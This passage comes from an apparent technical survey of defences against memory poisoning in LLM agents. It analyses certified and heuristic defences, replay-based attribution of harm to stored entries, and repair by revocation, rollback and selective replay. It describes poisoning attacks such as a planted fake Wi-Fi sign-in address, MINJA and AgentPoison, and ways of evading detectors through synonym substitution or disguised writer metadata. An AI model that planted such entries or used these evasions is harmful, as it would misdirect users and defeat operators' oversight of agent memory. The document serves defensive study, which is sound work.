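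In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no defence is sound if it bases an entry's authority on the entry's content or derivation history, because an attacker can launder both through summaries, trusted tools or several sources that seem to agree. Louck also proves that a system has to fix an entry's origin when the agent writes it. This is enough for a sound defence if the system also raises an entry's authority only on corroboration that one party can't fake by posing as several.

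SMSR signs entries at that moment, but the signature identifies the writer, not the original source. Louck's result helps explain why SMSR needs the sampling step and why the limit on bad entries matters so much.

### A vote with three labels

The proof of the bound assumes that the attacker needs more than half of the runs. But the harness returns an answer with the most common of three labels, which may not be a majority. With seven runs, three malicious answers beat two correct ones and two that are neither.

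This matters because the developers suggest raising the number of runs to seven, which by their formula lowers the bound from 10.4% to 7.1%. If three malicious answers can win, the formula has to count samples with three or more bad runs instead of four or more, which raises the worst case to 24.4%. This assumes that the clean runs always split evenly, which is unlikely, but a certificate is supposed to cover the worst case. With five runs, two malicious answers can at most tie with two correct ones, so the 10.4% bound holds if the harness never resolves a tie in the attacker's favour. If it always does, the worst case is 36.7%.

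The judge is a bigger problem. In the tests, each scenario came with a correct answer and a malicious one, so there was a definite right label for the judge to give. In a real company, a judge that has never seen the office's network policy can't tell whether an address is genuine. If it labels the false address "correct", that address is grouped with the genuine answers, and the harness might return it even though only one run produced it. At least one of the five samples contains the bad entry 76% of the time.

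If a judge could reliably recognise malicious answers, the agent could refuse to give them, and there would be little need for a vote. The developers checked the judge by having Sonnet label 84 responses again, and the two models agreed on 97.6% of them. But they collected no human labels, so the check doesn't show whether the models are right.

One change would probably fix both problems. The harness could group answers by the claim they make, such as a particular address or spending limit, and return a claim only if more than half of the runs support it. Otherwise the agent would say that it doesn't know. The judge would then only have to decide whether two answers make the same claim, which is much easier, and a false claim would need support from a majority of runs, as the proof assumes. Nobody has tested this version. It would decline to answer more often, especially when only one entry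 contains the answer.

### The bound applies to one question

A bound of 10.4% sounds fairly safe for one question, but the bad entry stays in memory. Suppose staff ask 20 questions that each bring it up. SMSR draws new samples every time, so at the worst case the chance of at least one false answer is:

1 − (1 − 0.104)²⁰ ≈ 0.89

At the measured rate of 8.0%, the chance of at least one false answer over 20 questions is still 81%. To keep the worst case below 10% over 20 questions, SMSR would need 23 runs and 46 model calls per question, even with a strict majority vote. Reusing the first answer when someone repeats a question would avoid some of the extra draws, but if that answer was false, everyone who asked the question again would receive it.

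Retrieval makes the risk accumulate in the same way. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) studied an attack whose planted entries were retrieved for only 14% of the targeted questions, and estimated that it would still reach 90% exposure within four sessions.

One successful attack can also weaken the protection for later questions. If the agent saves a record of its false answer, that record is a second bad entry with a valid signature, and the bound for the next question rises from 10.4% to 40.2%. An operator who relies on sampling should therefore prevent the agent from saving its own answers as facts.

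So this kind of certificate reduces how often a poisoned memory causes harm and gives the operator more time to find it. It's most useful for rare, important decisions, where ten model calls are a minor expense and a person can check the result. With an assistant that answers questions all day, the extra time will run out quickly.

### Agreement without a certificate

An earlier defence, *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also compares several memories but offers no proof. The agent retrieves several related entries and works out separately where each one would lead. A-MemGuard removes an entry if the reasoning based on it differs too much from the others. It stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" in a separate memory, and the agent revises its plan if the plan resembles a past lesson. This is meant to stop a bad answer from becoming a precedent for later ones.

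Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%, a figure that describes their best results. In the hospital-records test, the success rate measured at retrieval fell from 100% to about 2%, but the rates for the finished task were often much higher. The table shows the finished-task rates for an attack called AgentPoison, with two models and two search methods, DPR and REALM.

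| Task | Model and search method | Attack success, undefended | With A-MemGuard | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Hospital records | Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| Hospital records | GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Hospital records | Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |
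| General questions | GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36.0% | 23.3% | 63.0% → 76.7% |
| General questions | Llama 8B, DPR | 48.1% | 42.9% | 51.9% → 66.0% |
| General questions | GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 28.2% | 18.0% | 71.1% → 77.3% |
| General questions | Llama 8B, REALM | 53.8% | 34.4% | 59.5% → 54.2% |

Some of the remaining failures on general questions may be ordinary mistakes, because a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question can match the one the attacker wanted. Accuracy without an attack rose in four of the eight set-ups and fell in the other four, once by almost 12 points. In a separate test with MINJA, the attack described earlier that works through ordinary questions, the attack's success rate fell from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama.

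The comparison works better when the agent retrieves more memories. On hospital records with Llama and DPR, retrieving two entries left attack success at 42.1%, while retrieving eight lowered it to 4.3%. Like SMSR, A-MemGuard needs several good entries for every bad one. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is clean, and an attacker who can break that assumption turns the defence against the true entries. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that fills the store with forged entries that agree with each other, so that the true entries are the ones that differ. If the agent retrieves only one entry, there is nothing to compare it with. When *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on what agents choose to remember, adapted A-MemGuard to its tests, single entries went through without this check.

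The SMSR paper compares SMSR with a defence in the style of A-MemGuard, using the same 20 legitimate memories and one poisoned entry. In 450 trials of each defence, the attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against SMSR (36 trials) and 3.8% against the A-MemGuard-style defence (about 17). That difference is unlikely to be chance, so the A-MemGuard-style defence did better on this test, although it has no certificate. The paper calls the two results comparable because their confidence intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference.

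However, the version they tested works quite differently from the original. It answers each question once with memory and once without, and if the answers differ, it uses the one without memory. A model can't know a fictional company's spending limit without memory, so the answers nearly always differ and the agent ignores its memory. The developers note that the check always flagged the false policy for this reason. It would presumably flag true policies just as often, so the defence is safe largely because it rejects true and false memories alike. They gave no usefulness figure for it, so the 3.8% is little help in judging whether the defence is worth using.

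### A guarantee about detecting the entry

MEMSAD's guarantee concerns whether a detector flags the bad entry, not what the agent later answers. The detector runs before the agent saves anything. It turns the new entry and a list of recent user questions into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how closely they match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The score of an entry *c* averages its best match with its typical match:

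*s*(*c*) = ½ max cos(*c*, *q*) + ½ mean cos(*c*, *q*)

Here *q* ranges over the recent questions. MEMSAD rejects the entry if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless entries.

The idea is clever, because an attacker needs the entry to resemble the question or the agent won't retrieve it. Gowda proves that, for a detector using only the best match, any small continuous change to the vector that lowers the suspicion score also lowers the entry's rank in the search. From this comes the certificate. Let Δ be how much closer the planted entry is to the targeted question than the closest harmless entry is. MEMSAD is supposed to detect the planted entry with certainty if:

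Δ > κσ + η

Here κ is the number of standard deviations, set to 2, σ is the standard deviation of the harmless scores, and η allows for error in estimating the threshold. The guarantee also requires the targeted question to be in the recent history and not to be unusual. It doesn't cover an entry that is only slightly closer than the harmless ones, although a slight lead is enough for an attacker's entry to be retrieved.

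The proof also seems to have a gap. It assumes that some harmless entry already scores near the alarm threshold for the targeted question, which may not be true if memory doesn't cover the subject. Suppose the closest harmless entry has a similarity of 0.1 to the question and the planted one 0.3. The difference is far above the 0.08 margin that Gowda gives as required. But if the planted entry is no closer to any other question, its score can't exceed 0.3, so a detector using one of Gowda's thresholds, 0.473, would miss it. The false Wi-Fi policy could be such a case if the agent had no other notes about the network.

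Gowda acknowledges another weakness, which is that vectors change continuously in the proof but people write in discrete words. Replacing four or five words in an entry with synonyms can lower its score without affecting its rank. These replacements let 80% to 100% of planted entries escape detection, and the agent retrieved them as often as before. For MINJA, Gowda reports that the certificate's condition still held after the changes, although 80% of the entries escaped. Both results can't be true of the same entries, so the condition may hold only on average, or the gap in the proof may matter in practice.

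Even when attackers used no synonyms, MEMSAD at its normal setting caught 40% of MINJA entries, 20% of InjecMEM entries and none from AgentPoison. It caught all the AgentPoison entries once Gowda calibrated it on questions containing the attacker's trigger phrase, which a defender normally wouldn't know. MEMSAD raised no false alarms in 20 tests of 1,000 harmless entries each. Combined with two other checks, it detected all three attacks, but the certificate doesn't cover the combination. The three checks together take about two milliseconds per entry, which is fast enough for an extra filter.

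### A guarantee about false alarms

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), a workshop paper, presents a defence whose guarantee concerns harmless memories instead of attacks. The defence looks for bad entries that arrive as a group. Each time the agent retrieves a batch of entries, a simple formula checks whether they share writers, were written within a short time, and come from the same session or context. If the pattern is suspicious enough, MemShield flags the batch without calling a model. Otherwise, a model scores each entry, and MemShield flags the batch if the highest score is above a threshold.

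The developers set that threshold with *N* batches known to be clean, using a method called conformal prediction. If new clean batches resemble the old ones, then:

P(judge flags a batch | clean) ≤ α + 1/(*N* + 1)

With a target α of 5% and 30 clean batches, the limit on false alarms is about 8.2%. It holds whichever model serves as the judge, but it doesn't limit how many attacks get through, so a judge that never flagged anything would satisfy it. On Mistral 7B, the threshold rose to its maximum and the judge caught no attacks, while the limit on false alarms still held.

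The guarantee also doesn't cover the first check, which can raise false alarms too. In the workshop abstract, Deshmukh and Das say the whole system stays within the 8.2% bound, but the presentation gives a measured false-alarm rate of 9.6%. The rate was above 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset. Each combination had only 30 clean batches, so some of this is noise. The developers recommend at least 200.

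MemShield detected about 99% of the attacks in its main tests, compared with 38% for the judge alone, and used about two-thirds fewer judge calls. When attackers disguised the writers, times and contexts together, detection fell to 47%.

MemShield can't detect a single planted entry, because there are no other planted entries to compare it with. SMSR's bound is strongest in that case. SMSR weakens quickly with two or three bad entries, while MemShield detected 73% of groups of two and 93% of groups of three. Using both therefore makes sense for a shared memory, though nobody has tested the combination or proved a bound for it. Neither defence removes the bad entry from the store.

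## Finding the memory behind a harmful action

If an employee types a password into a fake sign-in page because the office agent recommended it, the operator has to find out why the agent gave that advice. The model may have made up the address, the user may have pasted it into the conversation, or it may have come from a stored entry such as the false Wi-Fi note. If a poisoned entry was the cause and the operator changes only the model or prompt, the entry stays in memory and can cause the same harm again.

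### Why the model gets the blame

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied this problem with three agents that work together on financial or medical reports. The agents search one shared store, and the harness writes their outputs back to it after each session. The attacker can only upload documents, and uploads one that reads like a genuine compliance policy. This document leads the agents to report an identifier that the real rules prohibit, such as a customer number.

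The store keeps the document's text but no record of who supplied it, so the document has the same standing as the 90 genuine ones around it. The researchers also tested FIDES, an existing defence that labels information by how far the agent should trust it. FIDES keeps its labels in the running session, not in the store. In the 101 tests where the attack could do harm, FIDES blocked 99 attacks in the first session and none in the second.

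The researchers then took 64 cases in which a planted document had caused harm and applied three automated methods that use the logs to work out what went wrong. The table shows how many cases each method attributed to each cause.

| Method | Memory | Model | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Narrow the log down by halves | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Go through the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

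The paper's abstract states that the attribution system identified the model as the cause in all 64 failures, but only one of the three methods did so. Ahad and colleagues count the ambiguous verdicts as failures too, because they expect an organisation to retrain its model after getting one. That's plausible, but they didn't test it.

The abstract also overstates how badly the safety classifiers did. It reports that four classifiers flagged nothing at 510 checkpoints. In the detailed results, there were 508 checkpoints and only two of the classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, flagged nothing. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports. WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents at upload, so an operator using it would have had some warning.

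AprielGuard's result is still surprising, since its developers trained it on memory poisoning. The researchers attribute the result to the policy wording, which makes the documents look legitimate. But the wording is probably not the whole explanation, because when they rewrote five of the documents as blunt commands, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each caught only one, while WildGuard caught four.

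Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model cannot distinguish a poisoned agent from one with a badly trained model. They argue that a misaligned model with a clean memory could have produced any set of logs that came from the poisoned agent. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) reports a similar result for passive observation, where the responsible memory can remain hard to identify even after someone has detected the attack.

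The proof applies only to an investigator who never changes the memory and doesn't look closely at the documents the agents retrieved. In 59 of the 65 cases where a planted document affected the main test model, the model's reasoning cited that document as its authority, so reading the reasoning would often have given a good lead. Removing the document and running the model again would also help, because a misaligned model would keep including the customer numbers and a sound one would normally stop.

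### Running the case again

In this kind of experiment, called replay, the operator runs the recorded case again with one thing changed and compares the results. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, runs four versions of a case, varying the user's request and the retrieved content separately. It was built for hostile text that arrives during a session, but the same four runs can also test a stored memory.

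| User's request | Retrieved content | What it suggests if the harmful action recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | The operator can reproduce the harm |
| Neutral | Original | The content can cause the harm without the user's request |
| Original | Cleaned | The request or the model is probably responsible |
| Neutral | Cleaned | The model or the rest of the set-up is probably responsible |

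The replay mustn't send real emails or move real money, so the harness has to return recorded tool results and simulate actions. The two runs being compared should also start from the same state. *DriftGuard* restores the same checkpoint, tool state and copy of the environment for both, and uses the same random seed. It compares the first action the agent takes in each run, which is more useful than comparing the wording of the replies.

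If the content caused the harm, the next step is to find the entry responsible. Ahad and colleagues do this by elimination. They run the original case three times and continue only if the harm occurs in at least two runs. Then they remove one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and run the case three times without it. They stop at the first document whose removal prevents the harm in at least two of the three runs.

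This procedure found the planted document in 21 of 25 attacks, while a tool that examines only the content of documents found it in none. In one of the four failures, the harm didn't recur, so there was nothing to diagnose. In the other three, the model gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the researchers had removed the document. They attribute this to the clinical vocabulary in the agents' earlier outputs, which the harness had written back to the store. If they're right, deleting the document wouldn't have repaired the agent.

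The researchers also report no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, but this is weak evidence. A harmless case normally has no harm to reproduce, so the procedure stops at its first step without identifying a cause. The harder test is whether it identifies the wrong document when there is real harm. The researchers repeated the whole evaluation six times, making adjustments between rounds, until the results met their targets. Two of the earlier rounds each had one false alarm.

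An entry can also cause harm without being malicious. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from storage to repair, lists several ways an agent can misuse a sound memory. The agent may apply a rule outside its proper scope, treat an expired fact as current, or attach a note to the wrong person. Suppose a user asks the agent to copy an accountant on one client's invoices, and the agent does it for every client. Removing the note would stop the harm, so replay would identify it as the cause. But the note was correct, and the right repair is to restore the condition that it applies only to that client.

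### Ranking the suspects

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine replay with a second source of evidence. For each harmful incident, they remove each retrieved entry in turn and calculate its influence:

influence(*mᵢ*) = *h*(*q*, *y*) − *h*(*q*, *y*₋ᵢ)

Here *q* is the request, *y* is the original answer, *y*₋ᵢ is the answer without entry *mᵢ*, and *h* measures harm. In the tests, *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, so an entry scores 1 if removing it ends the harm and 0 if the harm continues. An entry's total is the sum of its scores over all incidents.

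The other signal is how badly an entry fits with the rest of memory:

anomaly(*mᵢ*) = Σⱼ *w*(*mᵢ*, *mⱼ*) × sim(*mᵢ*, *mⱼ*)

The sum covers the entries closest in meaning to *mᵢ*. The term sim measures how close two entries are, and *w* measures how much they contradict each other, as judged by a small language model. MemAudit puts the influence and anomaly scores on a common scale, adds them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and removes the entries with the highest totals.

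Tan and colleagues tested this against MINJA, the attack that plants false records through ordinary questions. In one task, false records made up 20% of the memory and changed the agent's answers to certain multiple-choice questions. In the other, they made up 15% and led a shopping agent to buy the attacker's product. The table shows the attack success rate before and after removal, with the same number of records deleted at random for comparison.

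| Task | Model | Before | Random deletion | Influence only | Anomaly only | Both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 49% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions | DeepSeek | 70% | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 83% | 87% | 48% | 47% | 0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 82% | 46% | 45% | 0% |
| Shopping | DeepSeek | 80% | 78% | 46% | 50% | 0% |

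(In another of their tables, the 10% for DeepSeek is 0%.)

Combining the two signals clearly works better than using either alone, but its performance depends heavily on their weights. On the question task with GPT-4o, attack success was still 34% when influence had a weight of 0.4, and 29% at 0.8. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks they used for the main results, and an operator with a different memory has no obvious way to find the right setting. They also don't report how many harmless entries MemAudit deleted, which matters to anyone who wants to keep using the memory.

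The anomaly score can miss false notes because of how it is calculated. Suppose a false note contradicts three true ones, with a contradiction of 1 and a similarity of 0.8 in each case. The false note scores 2.4 and each true note scores 0.8, so the false one stands out. But if three false notes each contradict the same three true ones, all six score 2.4, and the score can't distinguish the false notes from the true ones. If memory has no other notes on a subject, a false note about it has nothing to contradict and scores zero.

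The experiments show the same limit. When poisoned entries rose to 25% of the memory in the question task, attack success after the audit was 60% on GPT-4o and 70% on DeepSeek. In the shopping task, a 24% share made the audit useless, with attack success between 80% and 87% on the three models. Tan and colleagues think that rolling back or cleaning the whole memory may be better then. An operator won't know the share of poisoned entries in advance, but can suspect that it is too high for the audit if the harm continues after the most suspect entries are removed.

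### Two bad entries that each look harmless

The influence score can fail with as few as two poisoned entries. Say the agent's memory holds the original Wi-Fi note, A, and a later note, B, in which the agent recorded that it had fixed the connection by sending the user to the same false address. Either note alone is enough to produce the harmful advice.

| Entries removed | Harm | Influence score |
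|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | |
| A | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Each of the two notes gets the same score as a harmless note about the office's opening hours, so an operator who tested entries one at a time would rule out both and probably blame the model.

The operator can find the pair by removing all the suspects and then putting them back one at a time, because either note brings the harm back by itself. This test misses entries that are harmful only together, as in the combined attacks of the MemPoison benchmark, because no single entry does anything alone. Removing one entry at a time finds those, because the attack fails if any necessary entry is missing. It therefore makes sense to run both tests.

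An attack can escape both tests. Suppose the harm needs two different pieces and memory holds two copies of each. Removing any one entry leaves a spare copy, and restoring any one entry supplies only half of what the attack needs. The operator would have to remove or restore entries in groups. If the harness has kept a lineage graph, one obvious group is everything that came from the same web page, and removing it would remove the spare copies in a single test. Without that graph, the operator has to guess which entries belong together.

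### Which logs an investigation needs

All of these tests start from a list of the entries that were in the agent's context. If nobody logged that list, Tan and colleagues reconstruct it by rerunning the memory search. This works only if the memory and the search method haven't changed, and after a few weeks of edits and compaction they often will have.

Many operators have only a log of the agent's tool calls. Leong's *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* tested whether attacks can be detected from such a log, using a classifier that looks mainly for a memory read followed by an outgoing email. When GPT-4.1 had to call a tool to read its memory, the attack succeeded in 39 of 60 sessions, and the classifier flagged all 39. When the harness searched memory itself and inserted the results into the prompt, the attack succeeded in 57 of 60 sessions,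 and the classifier flagged none of them because the log contained no memory reads.

A logged read doesn't prove a cause either, because the agent may not have used what it read. In another of Leong's experiments, the harmful rule was already in the prompt, but in 12 of the 40 successful attacks the agent still looked up unrelated, harmless facts before it sent the email. An investigator who relied on the order of events would have blamed those facts.

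An earlier version of the study recommended this pattern as a first filter for attacks. The latest version, from September 2026, withdraws that recommendation because agents doing legitimate work produce the same pattern. In tests on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, the classifier flagged 24.7% of sessions when reading memory was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. As with prompt scanners, most alerts would be false because attacks are rare. If 1% of sessions are attacks and the classifier catches 98% of them, only 3.85% of its alerts are real at the lower false-alarm rate and 1.69% at the higher one. Leong also tried flagging a session only if it showed the pattern and the email went outside the company, but this still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors.

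Given these figures, the pattern can't serve as an alarm, but it has some use after an incident, when the operator already knows that something went wrong. The entries the agent read just before the harmful action are a sensible place to start the replays.

Developers can narrow the search by having the harness log which memory entries it reads. Leong points out that OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, already has separate record types for retrieval and memory operations. The log would show which entries the harness had inserted, but not which of them influenced the action. It would help least with an agent like Hermes, which loads its whole memory file at the start of each session, so any entry in the file could be the cause.

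An operator who wants to be able to replay an incident needs to keep more than the tool calls:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact text of each entry loaded, and how it was loaded | This is the list of suspects |
| A copy of the memory from before the session | Someone may since have edited or compacted it |
| The system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results | The replay has to start from the same inputs |
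| The versions and settings of the model and harness | An update can change the result |
| The full details of each action, including recipients | The operator has to recognise the same harm when it recurs |

The last row is easy to neglect. Leong's logs from the comparison of the two set-ups didn't keep the recipients in a usable form, so Leong could count emails to unauthorised addresses but couldn't check whether they went to the address the attack had planted. Full logs also contain private messages and possibly the hostile text, so the operator should limit who can read them and make sure the agent can't search them as if they were memory.

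### Chance and the number of reruns

Models don't always do the same thing twice, so an entry can look guilty by luck. Suppose the harm occurs in 70% of runs. If the operator removes an innocent entry and runs the case three times, the chance that at most one run shows the harm is:

3 × 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

Under a majority vote, each entry that did not cause the harm therefore has a 22% chance of being identified as the cause. A procedure that stops at the first apparent cause is even more likely to make a mistake. If it tests five such entries before the real cause, it has about a 70% chance of stopping at one of them. That chance would be under 4% if the harm occurred in 95% of runs. Both DriftGuard and Ahad and colleagues use three runs, which are enough for an attack that nearly always works but not for an erratic one.

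Fifteen runs per entry would reduce the 22% chance to 5%. Blaming an entry only if the harm disappears in all three runs takes fewer runs and lowers the chance to 2.7%. But this rule can miss the real cause if the harm sometimes happens without that entry, as it did with gpt-oss-20b and the patient identifiers. In either case, the operator should repeat the test on the entry most likely to be the cause before deleting anything.

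Fixing the random seed removes some of the variation, but an operator who uses a model over the internet doesn't control everything that affects its output. In one of Leong's experiments, the provider reported three different identifiers for its underlying system across 324 sessions that used the same named model and the least random setting. Leong didn't send identical requests to compare the answers, so it's unclear how much the system differences affected the output. An operator should at least rerun the original case alongside each changed version, instead of comparing new runs with an old log.

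The number of tests also grows quickly. If the agent had ten entries in its context, removing each one and then restoring each one takes 20 tests, or 60 runs at three runs per test. Testing every pair adds 45 tests. Testing every possible group would take 1,023 tests and over 3,000 runs, which is impractical if each run takes an hour of agent work. Ahad and colleagues suggest searching the likeliest combinations first, but they haven't tried it, and nobody has shown how to find a group of entries that act only together in a reasonable number of runs.

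But an operator can stop the harm before finding the exact entry, by quarantining every entry that the agent loaded in the harmful session. One test is enough to check whether this works. If the harm stops, the operator can leave all of them in quarantine and look for the harmful ones later, though the agent loses some useful memories in the meantime. If the harm continues, the cause is probably somewhere else, and there's no point in testing the entries one by one.

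## Repairing memory by revocation, rollback and replay

An operator can quarantine everything from a harmful session for a while, but the agent will eventually need some of those memories back. Once the operator identifies the bad source, such as the false Wi-Fi page, they can repair the memory in four main ways.

| Choice | Entries made from the bad source | Useful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the bad entry | Stay in use | Mostly stay |
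| Wipe the whole memory | Go | Go |
| Roll back to an earlier save | Go, if the save is old enough | Anything learned since the save goes, unless the system reruns the later sessions |
| Revoke all descendants and replay the affected writes | Go, if the lineage record is complete | Stay, or the system rebuilds them |

In the earlier lineage example, the agent merged the user's report about the Wi-Fi (A) and the page's false claim (B) into a summary (C), then recorded its own advice (D). Deleting only B leaves the false address in C and D. Wiping the whole memory also loses the user's report. Revoking B and its descendants removes B, C and D, and the harness can then rewrite the summary from A alone.

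Even deleting a planted memory cleanly is difficult. *MemSecBench* tested repair after successful poisoning and found that it removed the planted memory and kept the harmless ones in only 56.1% of cases. Damage to harmless memories was the more common reason for failure. Wiping the whole memory is more reliable and makes sense for an agent that has learned little. A rollback has to restore a version from before the agent saved the bad entry, which may have happened weeks before the first harmful action.

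### Selective replay step by step

Uyar (2026), in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, built the fourth option for a simple agent that can only search and read local text files. Every object in its log and memory lists the objects it was made from. The repair works as follows:

1. The operator marks one or more objects as suspicious, such as the result of reading a certain file.
2. The system follows the links forward and lists every memory entry and summary that came from those objects, directly or through other entries.
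3. It revokes all the listed entries that are still active.
4. It finds the writes that produced them and checks whether it can clean each write's inputs. It can leave out a revoked input or replace it with a version that it has already rebuilt.
5. If the inputs can be cleaned, it runs those writes again and stores the new results. It doesn't rerun the rest of the session.
6. If a write depended on something contaminated that it can't repair, it restores an earlier checkpoint of the whole memory and reruns everything that came after.

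The fallback in step 6 is necessary because a poisoned note can affect what the agent does as well as what it writes. If the note led the agent to ask the user a different question, the user's answer to that question is in the log, and replaying the write won't change it.

In Uyar's travel case, the agent reads a malicious reference file in the first session, with an instruction to consult a restricted document for future questions about reimbursement. The agent stores a note of this instruction, along with a harmless fact about the reimbursement tier for contractors. In the second session, the agent follows the note and opens the restricted document.

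The experiment then marks the original read of the file as suspicious and continues both with and without a repair. Without one, the agent goes back to the restricted document in the third session. With selective replay, the system revokes four entries and reruns two writes, without needing the fallback. The agent then consults the public travel policy, and in the fourth session it still has the contractor fact it needs for a question about hotel limits.

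### What each choice kept

Uyar compared the methods on eight such cases, each with searchable memory and with a rolling summary that the agent keeps updating. The table gives the results for explicit attacks. "Useful memory kept" is the accuracy on a final question that depends on something harmless the agent learned earlier. The last two columns count the model calls made after the operator has identified the source.

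| Method | Attack still works | Useful memory kept | Calls, searchable memory | Calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the source | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Reset the memory | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke without replay | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Roll back and rerun | No | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Revocation alone keeps nothing useful because it also removes harmless facts that the agent stored from the same material. Replay restores those facts. Rollback does equally well here, but only because Uyar's version reruns the later sessions. An ordinary restore from a backup would lose whatever the agent had learned since the backup was made.

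On searchable memory, Uyar reports that selective replay takes 9 calls, compared with 17 for rollback. Doing nothing takes 8, presumably for the follow-up sessions themselves, so the repair adds 1 call with selective replay and 9 with rollback. That gap should grow with time, because rollback reruns every session since the poisoning, while replay reruns only the affected writes. Replay would therefore help most with an entry that lay dormant for months.

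Selective replay loses its advantage on rolling summaries, where it fell back to rollback every time. This is probably hard to avoid, because each summary builds on the one before and a single bad sentence makes every later summary suspect. Many products now maintain memory this way, but an operator who expects to need repairs has good reason to prefer separate entries.

Uyar describes the deletion baselines as discarding everything the agent carried forward, which is much harsher than removing one line from a file. Their zeros therefore don't show that deleting a single entry would stop an attack, or that it would lose all useful memory.

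These runs also used a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. For the live test, Uyar ran only two of the eight cases, three times each, on one model, qwen2.5:14b, with and without the repair. The attack persisted in all six unrepaired runs and in none of the six repaired ones, and every repaired run answered both follow-up questions correctly. Six successes in six runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%, and Uyar had chosen the settings where the method looked strongest. Live runs with rolling summaries were less stable.

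Uyar also told the system which source was bad, usually a single file read. In a real incident, the operator has to find the source first, and if they miss a second one, its descendants remain in memory. The repair depends just as much on the lineage record, and it can't trace entries past a helper agent that didn't name its source.

### Withdrawing first, rebuilding later

An agent that keeps working during a repair can act on an affected entry before the system repairs it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes all entries derived from the bad one out of use at once. It then tries to rebuild them from material that is still valid, and puts each one back in use only if the new version passes a check.

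The researchers also tested how six existing memory systems, including mem0 and Zep, respond when someone deletes or corrects a source, or when a tool used by stored procedures changes. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent, and over 92% of its later actions still used outdated information. MemoRepair reduced both figures to zero. That result follows from the design, because the researchers gave it a complete record of which items influenced which.

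After a deletion, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the items it considered repairable on a benchmark of tool use and 5.1% on one of long task histories. After a correction, which supplies a replacement for the bad source, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%, respectively. Many items can't be computed without the source they came from. An operator who knows the office's real sign-in procedure should therefore enter it during the repair instead of only removing the false one.

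Rebuilding takes model calls, so MemoRepair also selects which items are worth the effort. Each item *i* has a value *wᵢ* and a cost *cᵢ*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the system rebuilds it and 0 if not. The system maximises:

Σ (*wᵢ* − λ*cᵢ*)*xᵢ*

The method may choose an item only if it also rebuilds everything that item depends on, and a larger λ penalizes spending more heavily. On the tool benchmark, it restored 22.4% after deletions, compared with 24.6% when attempting everything, at 61% of the cost. Skipped items stay out of service, so saving money this way reduces usefulness but not safety.

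### Replaying only what the answer needs

Uyar's method repairs an agent's future behaviour but doesn't correct its past answers. The system in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also produces a corrected answer to the request that went wrong. It links memories to the claims, plans, tool calls and answers that used them, then follows those links forward from the faulty memory. A later step is suspect only if it used the faulty memory or something derived from it.

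The system then checks whether each affected claim also rests on a source unrelated to the fault, and keeps the claims that do. It uses fixed rules to delete the faulty memories and quarantine some of the unsupported ones. The same rules select which affected steps to rerun, based on whether they could have influenced the final answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faults were poisoned memories, outdated ones, memories about the wrong user and inaccurate summaries. Every method started with the faulty memories already identified. "Failure returned" is the share of corrected cases that failed again when a fresh agent loaded the repaired memory and received the same request. The last row is a version of the researchers' own system that reruns nearly every step.

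| Method | Answer corrected | Failure returned | Harmless memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete everything the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| A model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Replay what the answer needs | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Replay nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

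The new method corrected twelve more answers than the model-planned repair and used 42% fewer calls, but its corrections were less likely to last. Multiplying the share of answers corrected by the share that stayed correct gives about 63% for the new method, 68% for the model-planned repair and 78% for replaying nearly everything. An operator who mainly wants the agent to stay reliable should probably accept the extra calls.

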